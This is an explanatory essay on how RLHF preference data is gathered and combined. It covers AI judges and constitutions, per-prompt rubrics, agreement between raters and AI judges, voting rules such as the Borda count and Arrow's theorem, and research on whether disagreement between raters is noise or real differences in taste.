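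If the constitution has a principle that favours the reply a caring friend would give, the judge would probably choose the warm reply to the panicking presenter. If the principle favours the reply that wastes the least time, the judge would probably choose the blunt one. When the developer draws a principle at random for each comparison, the mix of principles shapes the preference data as the mix of raters used to. A list with three principles about kindness and one about brevity resembles a panel on which three quarters of the raters like warmth. But whoever writes the list sets that proportion, whereas an employer of human raters might not know it in advance.

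The original method didn't remove human raters altogether. Anthropic used AI judgments for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness.

#### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric covers one prompt, whereas a constitution applies to many. Developers took up rubrics in late 2024 and 2025 for tasks that have no single right answer, because a list of specific requirements is easier to check than overall quality. The museum exhibit rubric in Lambert's book has ten items. Five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and five are softer principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. An AI judge scores several answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

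In this invented rubric for the panicking presenter, an answer earns the full weight of each item it satisfies, so the weights can decide the result.

| Item | Weight | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practical plan for tonight | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Acknowledges the user's stress | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Is under 40 words | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 |

If the author changes priorities by swapping the weights for stress and length, the blunt reply wins 8 to 7, even though the judge's observations about both replies stay the same.

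A model often writes the rubric too. Lambert reprints one prompt that has a model write 7 to 20 items for a science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable items and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The people involved wrote the instructions for writing rubrics, so their preferences reach the trained model through two further layers of AI judgment. A student can still read every layer, which is more than most datasets of human judgments allow. But a large training set may have a separate rubric for every prompt, which would be a lot to read.

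#### Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents

Anthropic has changed its training methods substantially since 2022 but still uses a constitution, as Lambert notes in the seventh lecture. The version it published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values more than it lists rules. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible replies.

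OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. It also gives sample conversations with good and bad replies, much like the worked examples in labeler instructions.

Both documents make good teaching material because students can look up a case and argue about the answer. A class could take the two replies to the panicking presenter, find the passages that bear on tone, and see whether they settle which reply is better. But students can't check how much a given passage affected training.

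Publishing a document also lets outsiders comment on it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. They mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others. This group was far larger than the 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, and it commented on the rules instead of applying them. But the public's role was advisory, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

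### How closely AI judges match people

The obvious test of whether AI judges can stand in for human raters is whether they make the same choices. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three chat tests. The students could choose either answer or call a tie, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (56%). Cui and colleagues put chance agreement among the three options at 33%, which gives a kappa of about 0.40 between GPT-4 and a student and 0.34 between two students. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace one student as well as another student could. It matched the majority vote of the three students 69% of the time.

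Averages can hide large differences, however. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the students decide how often their own trained model beat a rival. On 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, the win rates were:

| Test | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
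| Average | 64.3% | 67.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-4 was 11 points harsher than the students on Evol-Instruct and 15 points more generous on UltraChat. These differences largely cancel out in the averages, which are three points apart, and Cui and colleagues call the two mostly consistent. Each test had at most 100 pairs, so some of the gap may be chance. The choice of AI judge also mattered, since Claude 3 Sonnet's average was nearly nine points higher than GPT-4's with the same instructions.

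On reasoning tasks, Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers. The expert's results were close to the students' majority judgments, while GPT-4 had declared too few ties and too many losses. Current models are far better at mathematics and programming than the GPT-4 of 2023, so that weakness has probably shrunk, but greater ability alone doesn't let a model judge whether a user wants a warm reply or a blunt one.

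Another test asks whether a reward model trained on AI judgments can predict human ones. A version trained only on UltraFeedback picked the human-preferred answer in about 67% of pairs, averaged over four human datasets. Cui and colleagues then added training data from three of those four. The accuracy changed as follows:

| Human dataset | UltraFeedback only | With human data added | Was this dataset added? |
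|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford's forum data | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Cui and colleagues take the flat result on WebGPT as a sign that UltraFeedback transfers well to new data. The result also suggests that the model learned from the human judgments what those raters liked in those tasks, but little about what people prefer in general. A developer who wants to match a specific group may still need judgments from that group.

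### Matching the majority is a different goal from representing everyone

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still not reflect many people's preferences. Suppose that for every pair of replies, 60% of people prefer the warm one and 40% prefer the blunt one. A judge that always picks the warm reply matches the majority every time and a randomly selected person 60% of the time. Two randomly selected people agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

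A second judge might pick the warm reply 60% of the time and the blunt one 40%, at random. Its choices would reflect the spread of views much better, but it would agree with a random person only 52% of the time, so the usual test would rank it below the judge that ignores the minority.

Cui and colleagues found the same pattern, with agreement of 56% between students, 60% between GPT-4 and a student, and 69% between GPT-4 and the majority. They conclude that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences". That is fair if the students differed mainly through carelessness, but if they wanted different things, GPT-4 was reflecting the larger group's preferences. The agreement rates fit either explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found in *Diverging Preferences* that AI judges tend to name a winner even when human raters split.

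A guide that teaches AI feedback first could address this by changing the judge's task. In the classroom exercise, students split 6–4 in favour of the warmer reply on three pairs. A judge that picks the warmer reply each time matches the majority on all three. If students instead ask it to estimate the share of the class that will prefer each reply, the correct answer for the warmer one is 60%, and an answer of 100% is 40 percentage points too high. To mark that exercise, the lecturer needs individual human votes, which UltraFeedback doesn't include.

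## The case for teaching whose preferences are learned

Every RLHF project has to decide who judges the answers and how to combine conflicting judgments. People who want guides to cover both decisions argue that these are steps in the method, like fitting a reward model. OpenAI's researchers discussed both in the same paper that set out the standard algorithm.

### Whom OpenAI was aligning to

Ouyang and colleagues observe that researchers often speak of aligning models with "human values", but they describe their own model more narrowly, as aligned with the preferences of three groups.

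The raters were the first influence on what the model learned, since they made the comparisons. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They were paid to judge answers, which may have affected their choices.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and ruled on hard cases, and one of their own preferences may be visible in the finished model. They told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

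OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts and so determined which tasks the model learned. Their aims can differ from those of the people who use their products. A company may want users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which the users may not want. The customers also weren't typical of the public, because OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

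Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think no model can suit everyone at once. To save money, they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so they usually couldn't see where contractors would have disagreed. They add that even with several labels per comparison, the average preference may be the wrong target. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

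This discussion takes up about a page of the paper, so even a short tutorial has room to summarise it.

### Four choices in a peer-review assistant

The thesis in chapter 6 of Stanford's textbook is that every technical choice is also a choice about whose preferences matter. The chapter applies this thesis to four stages: elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision. Its example is an AI assistant for conference reviewers that learns from their past reviews.

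Elicitation means collecting the data. A developer who collects more from people who write long reviews, because they seem thorough, may be favoring those with more time rather than more expertise. A professor with a light teaching load may write 800 words where an equally expert postdoc, working at midnight, writes 400. In one exercise, 60% of both junior and senior reviewers are highly expert. By its figures, seniors with enough time write at least 500 words in 62% of cases, compared with 22% for juniors who are short of time. Sampling in proportion to long reviews would therefore draw on these seniors almost three times as often as these juniors, for reasons unrelated to expertise.

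At the learning stage, the developer decides what a preference can depend on. A standard Bradley–Terry model gives each paper a fixed appeal, but a reviewer who has already reviewed six papers may turn down one they would normally accept. Stanford suggests subtracting a penalty that grows with workload. Without it, the model best fits reviewers with light loads, who Stanford expects are mostly senior. Because the penalty is the same for every paper, it cancels out when a reviewer compares two. It would help predict whether someone accepts a paper, but not which of two chatbot replies a tired rater prefers.

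At the aggregation stage, the developer decides how much weight each person gets. Senior researchers write more reviews, so a shared assistant trained on all past reviews would mostly learn their style. Chatbot data can have the same problem, because standard training gives each comparison equal weight. Suppose six raters like warm replies and label 50 pairs each, while four like blunt replies and label 150 each. Most of the raters prefer warmth, but blunt replies win 600 of the 900 comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer bluntness. If the developer gives each rater equal weight, warmth wins 60 to 40. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, as Stanford has students do when they modify DPO in another exercise, the two styles tie. Reweighting makes the result noisier, because it relies more heavily on the people who supplied the least data.

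The decision stage concerns what the system does with the preferences it has learned. The assistant could help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, or nudge them towards the community's norm. In Stanford's example, 30% of reviewers prefer a tone score of −0.8 (harsh), the rest prefer 0.6 (constructive), and the norm is 0.3. If the assistant moves everyone halfway to the norm, the harsh reviews improve to −0.25, but the constructive ones fall to 0.45.

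Stanford argues that small biases can grow as they pass through these stages. Junior reviewers who get poor help stop using the assistant, which then learns even less about them. In the chapter's worked example, a 10% sampling bias becomes a 40% gap in performance after one cycle of feedback. In the *Whose Preferences?* slides from Machine Learning from Human Preferences, a 10% advantage takes 15 rounds to reach 40%. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real system.

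The growth also depends on an assumption about how much extra data helps. The chapter's simplest formula raises the ratio between the two groups' quality to the power of 1.2 each round, so a 10% lead passes 40% in the seventh round and 300% by the fifteenth. With a power of 0.8, the lead would almost disappear. Students should therefore learn to check for feedback loops without expecting a particular size of effect.

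The thesis is probably too broad, because a developer who changes the learning rate seldom favours one group of raters over another. But the peer-review example shows that whom to ask and how to weight them are technical settings that benefit some people and disadvantage others.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

A reward model reduces all these people's preferences to a single number. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this practice to the fields from which RLHF borrowed its tools. They argue that RLHF conflates three ideas with different histories.

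Costs come from control engineering, where an engineer can define success exactly, for example as using the least energy. Rewards come from the study of animal learning, and reinforcement learning turned them into a signal for clearly defined goals. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally rely on the same action in the same situation earning the same reward. Preferences, which come from philosophy and economics, aren't stable in this way, and economists still dispute whether it makes sense to add up different people's preferences.

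RLHF applies algorithms designed for costs and rewards to human preferences. The algorithms still run, but there may be no best reply to a panicking presenter in the way that there can be a lowest possible energy use for a machine.

Lambert and colleagues distinguish the assumptions that researchers state and defend from the presumptions that practitioners simply work with. One presumption is that a single model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their individual utilities. Doing this properly would mean deciding, for instance, whether one user's relief at a warm reply outweighs another's irritation. With a plain table of choices, nobody has to decide this, because each click counts once however much the rater cares. A comparison about healthcare also gets the same weight as one about food, which Lambert and colleagues question.

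### The same votes under different rules

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should learn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. For the panicking presenter, A could be a warm reply, B a blunt one and C one in between.

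| Ranking, best to worst | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10) and C to A (15–8). Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the group's form a cycle, so the winner depends on the rule for counting votes.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that fitting a reward model applies one of these rules, the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it received, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. Here C has 25 wins, B has 24 and A has 20, and the fitted scores are about 0.12, 0.06 and −0.17. The model puts C first, although 13 of the 23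 voters prefer B to C.

Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count, or a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes | C, then B, then A |
| Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places | A, then B, then C |
| Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities | B, then C, then A |
| Majority vote on each pair, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit | Three-way tie |
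| Maximal lottery, a random choice with odds that no other option or mix of options can beat on average | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

Everyone's opinion is the same in every row. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote before training and treat the size of the majority as noise. In this example, taking the majority vote alone turns a win for C into a tie.

The rules also favour different kinds of answer. The Borda count suits compromises such as C, which only four voters put last. Critics object that it can reward bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. That might be good for a customer service chatbot but bad for one that writes poetry.

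The match with the Borda count is exact only if the developer knows how the whole population would vote on every pair and the model can give each answer any score. In practice, raters see few of the possible pairs. The *Aggregation* chapter of Stanford's Machine Learning from Human Preferences, which comes just before the chapter on whose preferences count, warns that oversampling long or controversial answers changes the voting rule. Real reward models also use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which this makes a model score one answer above another even though every rater prefers the lower-scored one.

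Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers have several people rank the same answers, combine the rankings using an openly chosen rule, and start training from the combined ranking. This would cost more than the usual practice of buying one judgment per pair of answers.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Some guides mention Arrow's impossibility theorem at this point, and it is easy to overstate. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, asked in 1951 what a rule for combining rankings could achieve with at least three options. He required it to accept any set of individual rankings and to produce a complete collective ranking without cycles. He added two conditions:

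- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all these requirements. Under a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B, whatever everyone else wants.

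A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle. If the model can handle any set of votes, respects unanimity and has no dictator, it must break the independence condition. In the example, the Borda count puts B above A. If every voter moved C to last place and kept A and B in the same order, A would lead by 35 points to 34. Removing C from the data would also put A ahead, by 12 votes to 11. So a developer can affect which of two answers scores higher by choosing which other answers to show the raters.

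Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns how votes produce a collective ranking. The Bradley–Terry model makes an assumption with the same name, but it concerns the odds between two options once the model has its scores. A fitted reward model can satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption and still violate Arrow's condition.

A rule can fail Arrow's conditions and still be reasonable. Machine Learning from Human Preferences explains that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of independence, which lets the ranking of A and B also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two answers, where a majority vote works well, or when people's rankings follow certain patterns. The cycle above depends on the four voters who rank the in-between reply last. If they had put it second, C would have beaten A by 15–8 and B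 by 14–9.

The theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't cover methods that measure how strongly people feel and compare that strength between people. Such comparisons are possible in theory, but economists dispute them. The theorem also takes the voters as given, so it doesn't help a developer decide who should vote.

### When raters apply somebody else's rules

Comparing annotation to voting may misdescribe the job. A contractor who marks down a long reply may only be following the developer's instructions, as a referee who awards a penalty is applying the rules. If so, the preferences are the developer's, and a more representative group of contractors would change little. This is the best objection to the comparison, and Ouyang and colleagues partly support it by listing themselves among the people their model is aligned to.

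In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) usefully distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labeling. In prescriptive labeling, annotators apply one view set out in the guidelines, as when a social media company wants to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the labels neither record the range of opinion nor reflect one view consistently.

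To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | What annotators had to decide | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
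| Control | Whether it met the criteria, using only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

So the objection is right that detailed rules can largely replace annotators' own views. But people in the control group agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions, so telling annotators to apply a standard isn't enough. Detailed criteria are also easier to write for hate speech than for everything that makes a chatbot's reply good.

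Instructions for rating chatbots often mix descriptive and prescriptive rules. Hugging Face's rule that "helpful" means whatever the rater finds more useful is descriptive. OpenAI's evaluation instructions are prescriptive about false premises and medical advice, but in unclear cases raters choose the reply they would rather receive. A single dataset can therefore reflect both OpenAI's policy and its contractors' tastes.

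Where the rules do decide the label, the preferences are those of the people who wrote the rules. Readers can then ask who took part in the writing and whose objections they ignored. The same questions apply to a constitution for an AI judge. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can leave out minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the process. They also see an advantage in written rules, because outsiders can read and challenge them if the developer publishes them.

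A guide could teach the practical consequences of this distinction. Descriptive labeling requires defining a population and, to represent it well, having dozens or even hundreds of people label each item. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected judgments from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. Prescriptive labeling needs far fewer people, but they need training, time to consult the guidelines, and a way to report cases the guidelines don't cover.

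### Whether this belongs in an ethics course

A lecturer might accept all this and still leave the topic to another course, because engineers have no special authority on whose wishes should count and a course on algorithms has little time for political philosophy. Lambert and colleagues quote an early proposal for reward modelling in which Leike and colleagues called the approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". On that view, somebody else can choose the values and engineers can then implement them.

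But the engineer still has to combine the votes, for example by training on every row with equal weight or by taking a majority vote first. A course that never mentions aggregation still teaches whichever rule its example code uses, and students may not realise that they could have chosen another. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for explaining whose preferences count, and with what weight. Its managers can't explain this fully unless someone on the team understands how the training code handles conflicting votes.

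Most of the material is also technical. Stanford teaches aggregation with theorems, a derivation and code. A lecturer can explain which answers each rule favours without saying which rule is fair, much as a statistics lecturer can explain the mean and the median without saying which to use. Stanford also covers questions closer to ethics, such as when an assistant should override a person's wishes, and a short course could reasonably leave these out.

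How much time to spend on aggregation also depends on the task. When nearly all raters prefer the same answer, all of these rules will usually select it.

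## Is disagreement between raters noise or information?

The choice of voting rule matters only when raters disagree, and how much it matters depends on why they disagree. Suppose 60% of the judgments on a pair favour answer A. Perhaps A is better and each rater has a 40% chance of choosing wrongly. A majority vote among 101 raters would then choose A about 98% of the time, so a guide could simply tell students to collect more votes. Or perhaps 60% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all of them would answer the same way if asked again. Extra votes would then only give a more precise estimate of the size of each group.

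Two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time under either explanation. Most published evidence on disagreement consists of agreement rates, so it can't show by itself which explanation is correct.

### Early agreement figures

The best-known rates date from 2020 to 2022 and are easy to misquote because they compare different people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers choose between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues followed with InstructGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with an assistant and pick the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when testing its safety.

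| Project | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Labelers with one another | 72% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |

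If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. Anthropic's lower figure is unsurprising because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and chose their regular workers for the quality of their conversations rather than for how often they agreed with others. Some of the disagreement was probably error, since the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

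Stiennon and colleagues blamed "substantial noise" on the comparisons being difficult and subjective, which doesn't separate labeler error from real differences in judgment. One of their examples is a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of the post but added that she was unsure whether to try on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Seven labelers split four to three. Their instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy but set no firm rule for weighing the two, so a careful labeler could defend either choice.

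Two results from the same project could reflect either noise or real differences in preference. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting may have removed mistakes, but it could produce a similar gain even if nobody had made any. Suppose that on every pair, 83% of people firmly prefer one summary and 17% the other. Two people then agree 72% of the time. A majority of three sides with the larger group in 92% of cases, and so agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. In the second result, researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. They may have pointed out details their colleagues had missed, or the more persuasive researchers may have persuaded the others to adopt their preferences.

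Instructions cause some disagreement too. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, researchers employed 70 full-time crowdworkers and found that the two groups disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided that their criteria for harmlessness had been too simple and revised them. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. This shows that the crowdworkers came to apply the researchers' standard, but not that their earlier judgments about gun control were mistakes.

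Single raters still agree only weakly with the group. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 online workers assessed 900 replies. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also handles numerical scores. It was 0.32 between each worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the human average. The researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers differed, tended to side with o3, and suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time. As with GPT-4 and the students, though, o3's agreement with the average doesn't show that it represents the minority.

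### Why raters split over the same answers

Explaining disagreement requires looking at individual votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

MultiPref's raters said which answer was better, if either, and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was significant. A pair with the votes "significantly A, slightly A, tie, slightly B" counts as split, but it wouldn't if the first vote were "slightly A". The rule therefore excludes many toss-ups, although when raters disagree, one significant preference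 is enough to include the pair.

| Measure | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so a disagreement between two raters who significantly prefer opposite answers counts 16 times as much as one between raters who are one step apart. Even so, both values are far below the 0.89 that NVIDIA reported for HelpSteer3 after filtering out the votes that agreed least.

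To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 split pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
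| Formatting | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | A user asks the model to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A wrong answer about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | Two objections to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
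| Safety concerns | Advice on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | A garbled piece of arithmetic | 4% | 4% |

Two raters can prefer different answers to the database request and both be right, because the user might have wanted either. One answer described the server in ordinary prose, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into.

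Length is the most common apparent cause of disagreement. Raters are often said to be biased towards long answers, and on average they may be, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A developer who corrects for length uniformly would then help some users but disadvantage others.

The evidence that disagreement reflects taste is good but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the answers, and a rater with no firm view on length might have picked the longer one on a whim. The percentages also cover only pairs on which raters disagreed. Answers often differ in length when raters agree, so the table doesn't show how much a difference in length adds to the chance of disagreement. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

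### Confident scores for divided raters

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models give two answers similar scores when raters are divided, as a good reward model should. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several ways and tested each version on 500 new pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

One version of the model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from labels that combined the raters' judgments by majority vote. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed that one was better, and by 0.86 when most raters called a tie. When some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

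Training Bradley–Terry models on every vote instead of majority labels made them less confident about everything, but no better at recognising pairs that split raters. It should have helped, because a model that fits a 60–40 split exactly gives the two answers rewards only 0.41 apart. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the winner fell from 79% to 67%. The test for recognising splits compared a pair that had significant preferences on both sides with a pair that did not, and checked whether the model gave the divided pair the smaller reward gap. The models succeeded 44% to 49% of the time with either kind of training, while guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

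Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Their model outputs an average and a spread, and learns to match the share of raters who chose each option on the form. It recognised divided pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the standard model at predicting which answer raters preferred. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, but they mean that disagreement is partly predictable, which it would not be if splits were entirely random. The pattern could still come from difficulty, since raters may make more mistakes on some pairs.

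AI judges were no better at recognising when raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge the standard instructions from a chatbot test and recorded how often it named a winner.

| Human judgments | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

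When raters disagreed and one answer complied with a risky request while the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favoured refusals that encouraged professional help and marked down those that simply stated the model couldn't comply. In a separate test on unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. A chatbot would therefore lose points if its developer had chosen to make it ask before guessing.

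### What one score learns from a divided group

If disagreement does reflect people's wishes, a table of choices still leaves out how much each person cares. Suppose A is the blunt reply to the panicking presenter and B is the warm one. Of the raters, 60% slightly prefer A, by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 3 units. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by

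d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The average benefit of choosing A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

The reward model therefore scores the blunt reply (A) higher, although the warm one (B) does more good on average. No algorithm can fix this using the same table, because the recorded choices would be identical if the second group preferred B by only 1 unit. In that case, A would be better by 0.2 on average.

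Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or a difference in instructions. They show that reward models follow the Borda count whatever the hidden context is, and that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

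Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify when averaging is harmless. A person's benefit from an answer is the group's average benefit plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, then, under a mild further condition, comparisons rank the answers by average benefit. Disagreement that meets these conditions is noise in a precise sense. A tired rater who occasionally misreads answers, regardless of their content, roughly meets them.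 The grant example doesn't, because people's deviations depend on whether an answer mentions the grant, and the poorer students' deviations are much larger.

Inconsistent judgments can be useful because people with weak preferences change their minds more often, which partly reveals how strong their preferences are. Suppose each rater in the blunt-or-warm example follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Those who slightly prefer A pick it 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B pick it 95% of the time, so B wins 54% of comparisons. A developer who removed every inconsistent judgment would lose the information about preference strength.

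Average benefit isn't necessarily the right target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and that catering to the people who hold the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average benefit, but DPO favours medium ones, which no group strongly prefers. They also show that if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person, a developer can partly correct DPO towards average benefit. Many published datasets don't allow this because they have no rater IDs.

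Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a model can detect hidden context that nobody recorded. They used Anthropic's public dataset, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They trained a model to predict an average score and a spread for each answer, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from hidden context. The estimates were 11% for the helpfulness data, 23% for the harmlessness data and 47% for the two combined. A different version of the model gave 37%, 47% and 59%, so the levels depend heavily on the method. In both versions, the estimate rose clearly when the data were combined, as one would expect if raters were following different instructions.

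### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to record. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later survey researchers found that many respondents answered questions they had no opinion on, partly to be cooperative. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same happens in RLHF, and that developers should check for it before debating how to combine votes.

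Researchers looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The strictest cases came from PRISM, where 44 pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points even though the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. One participant gave a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

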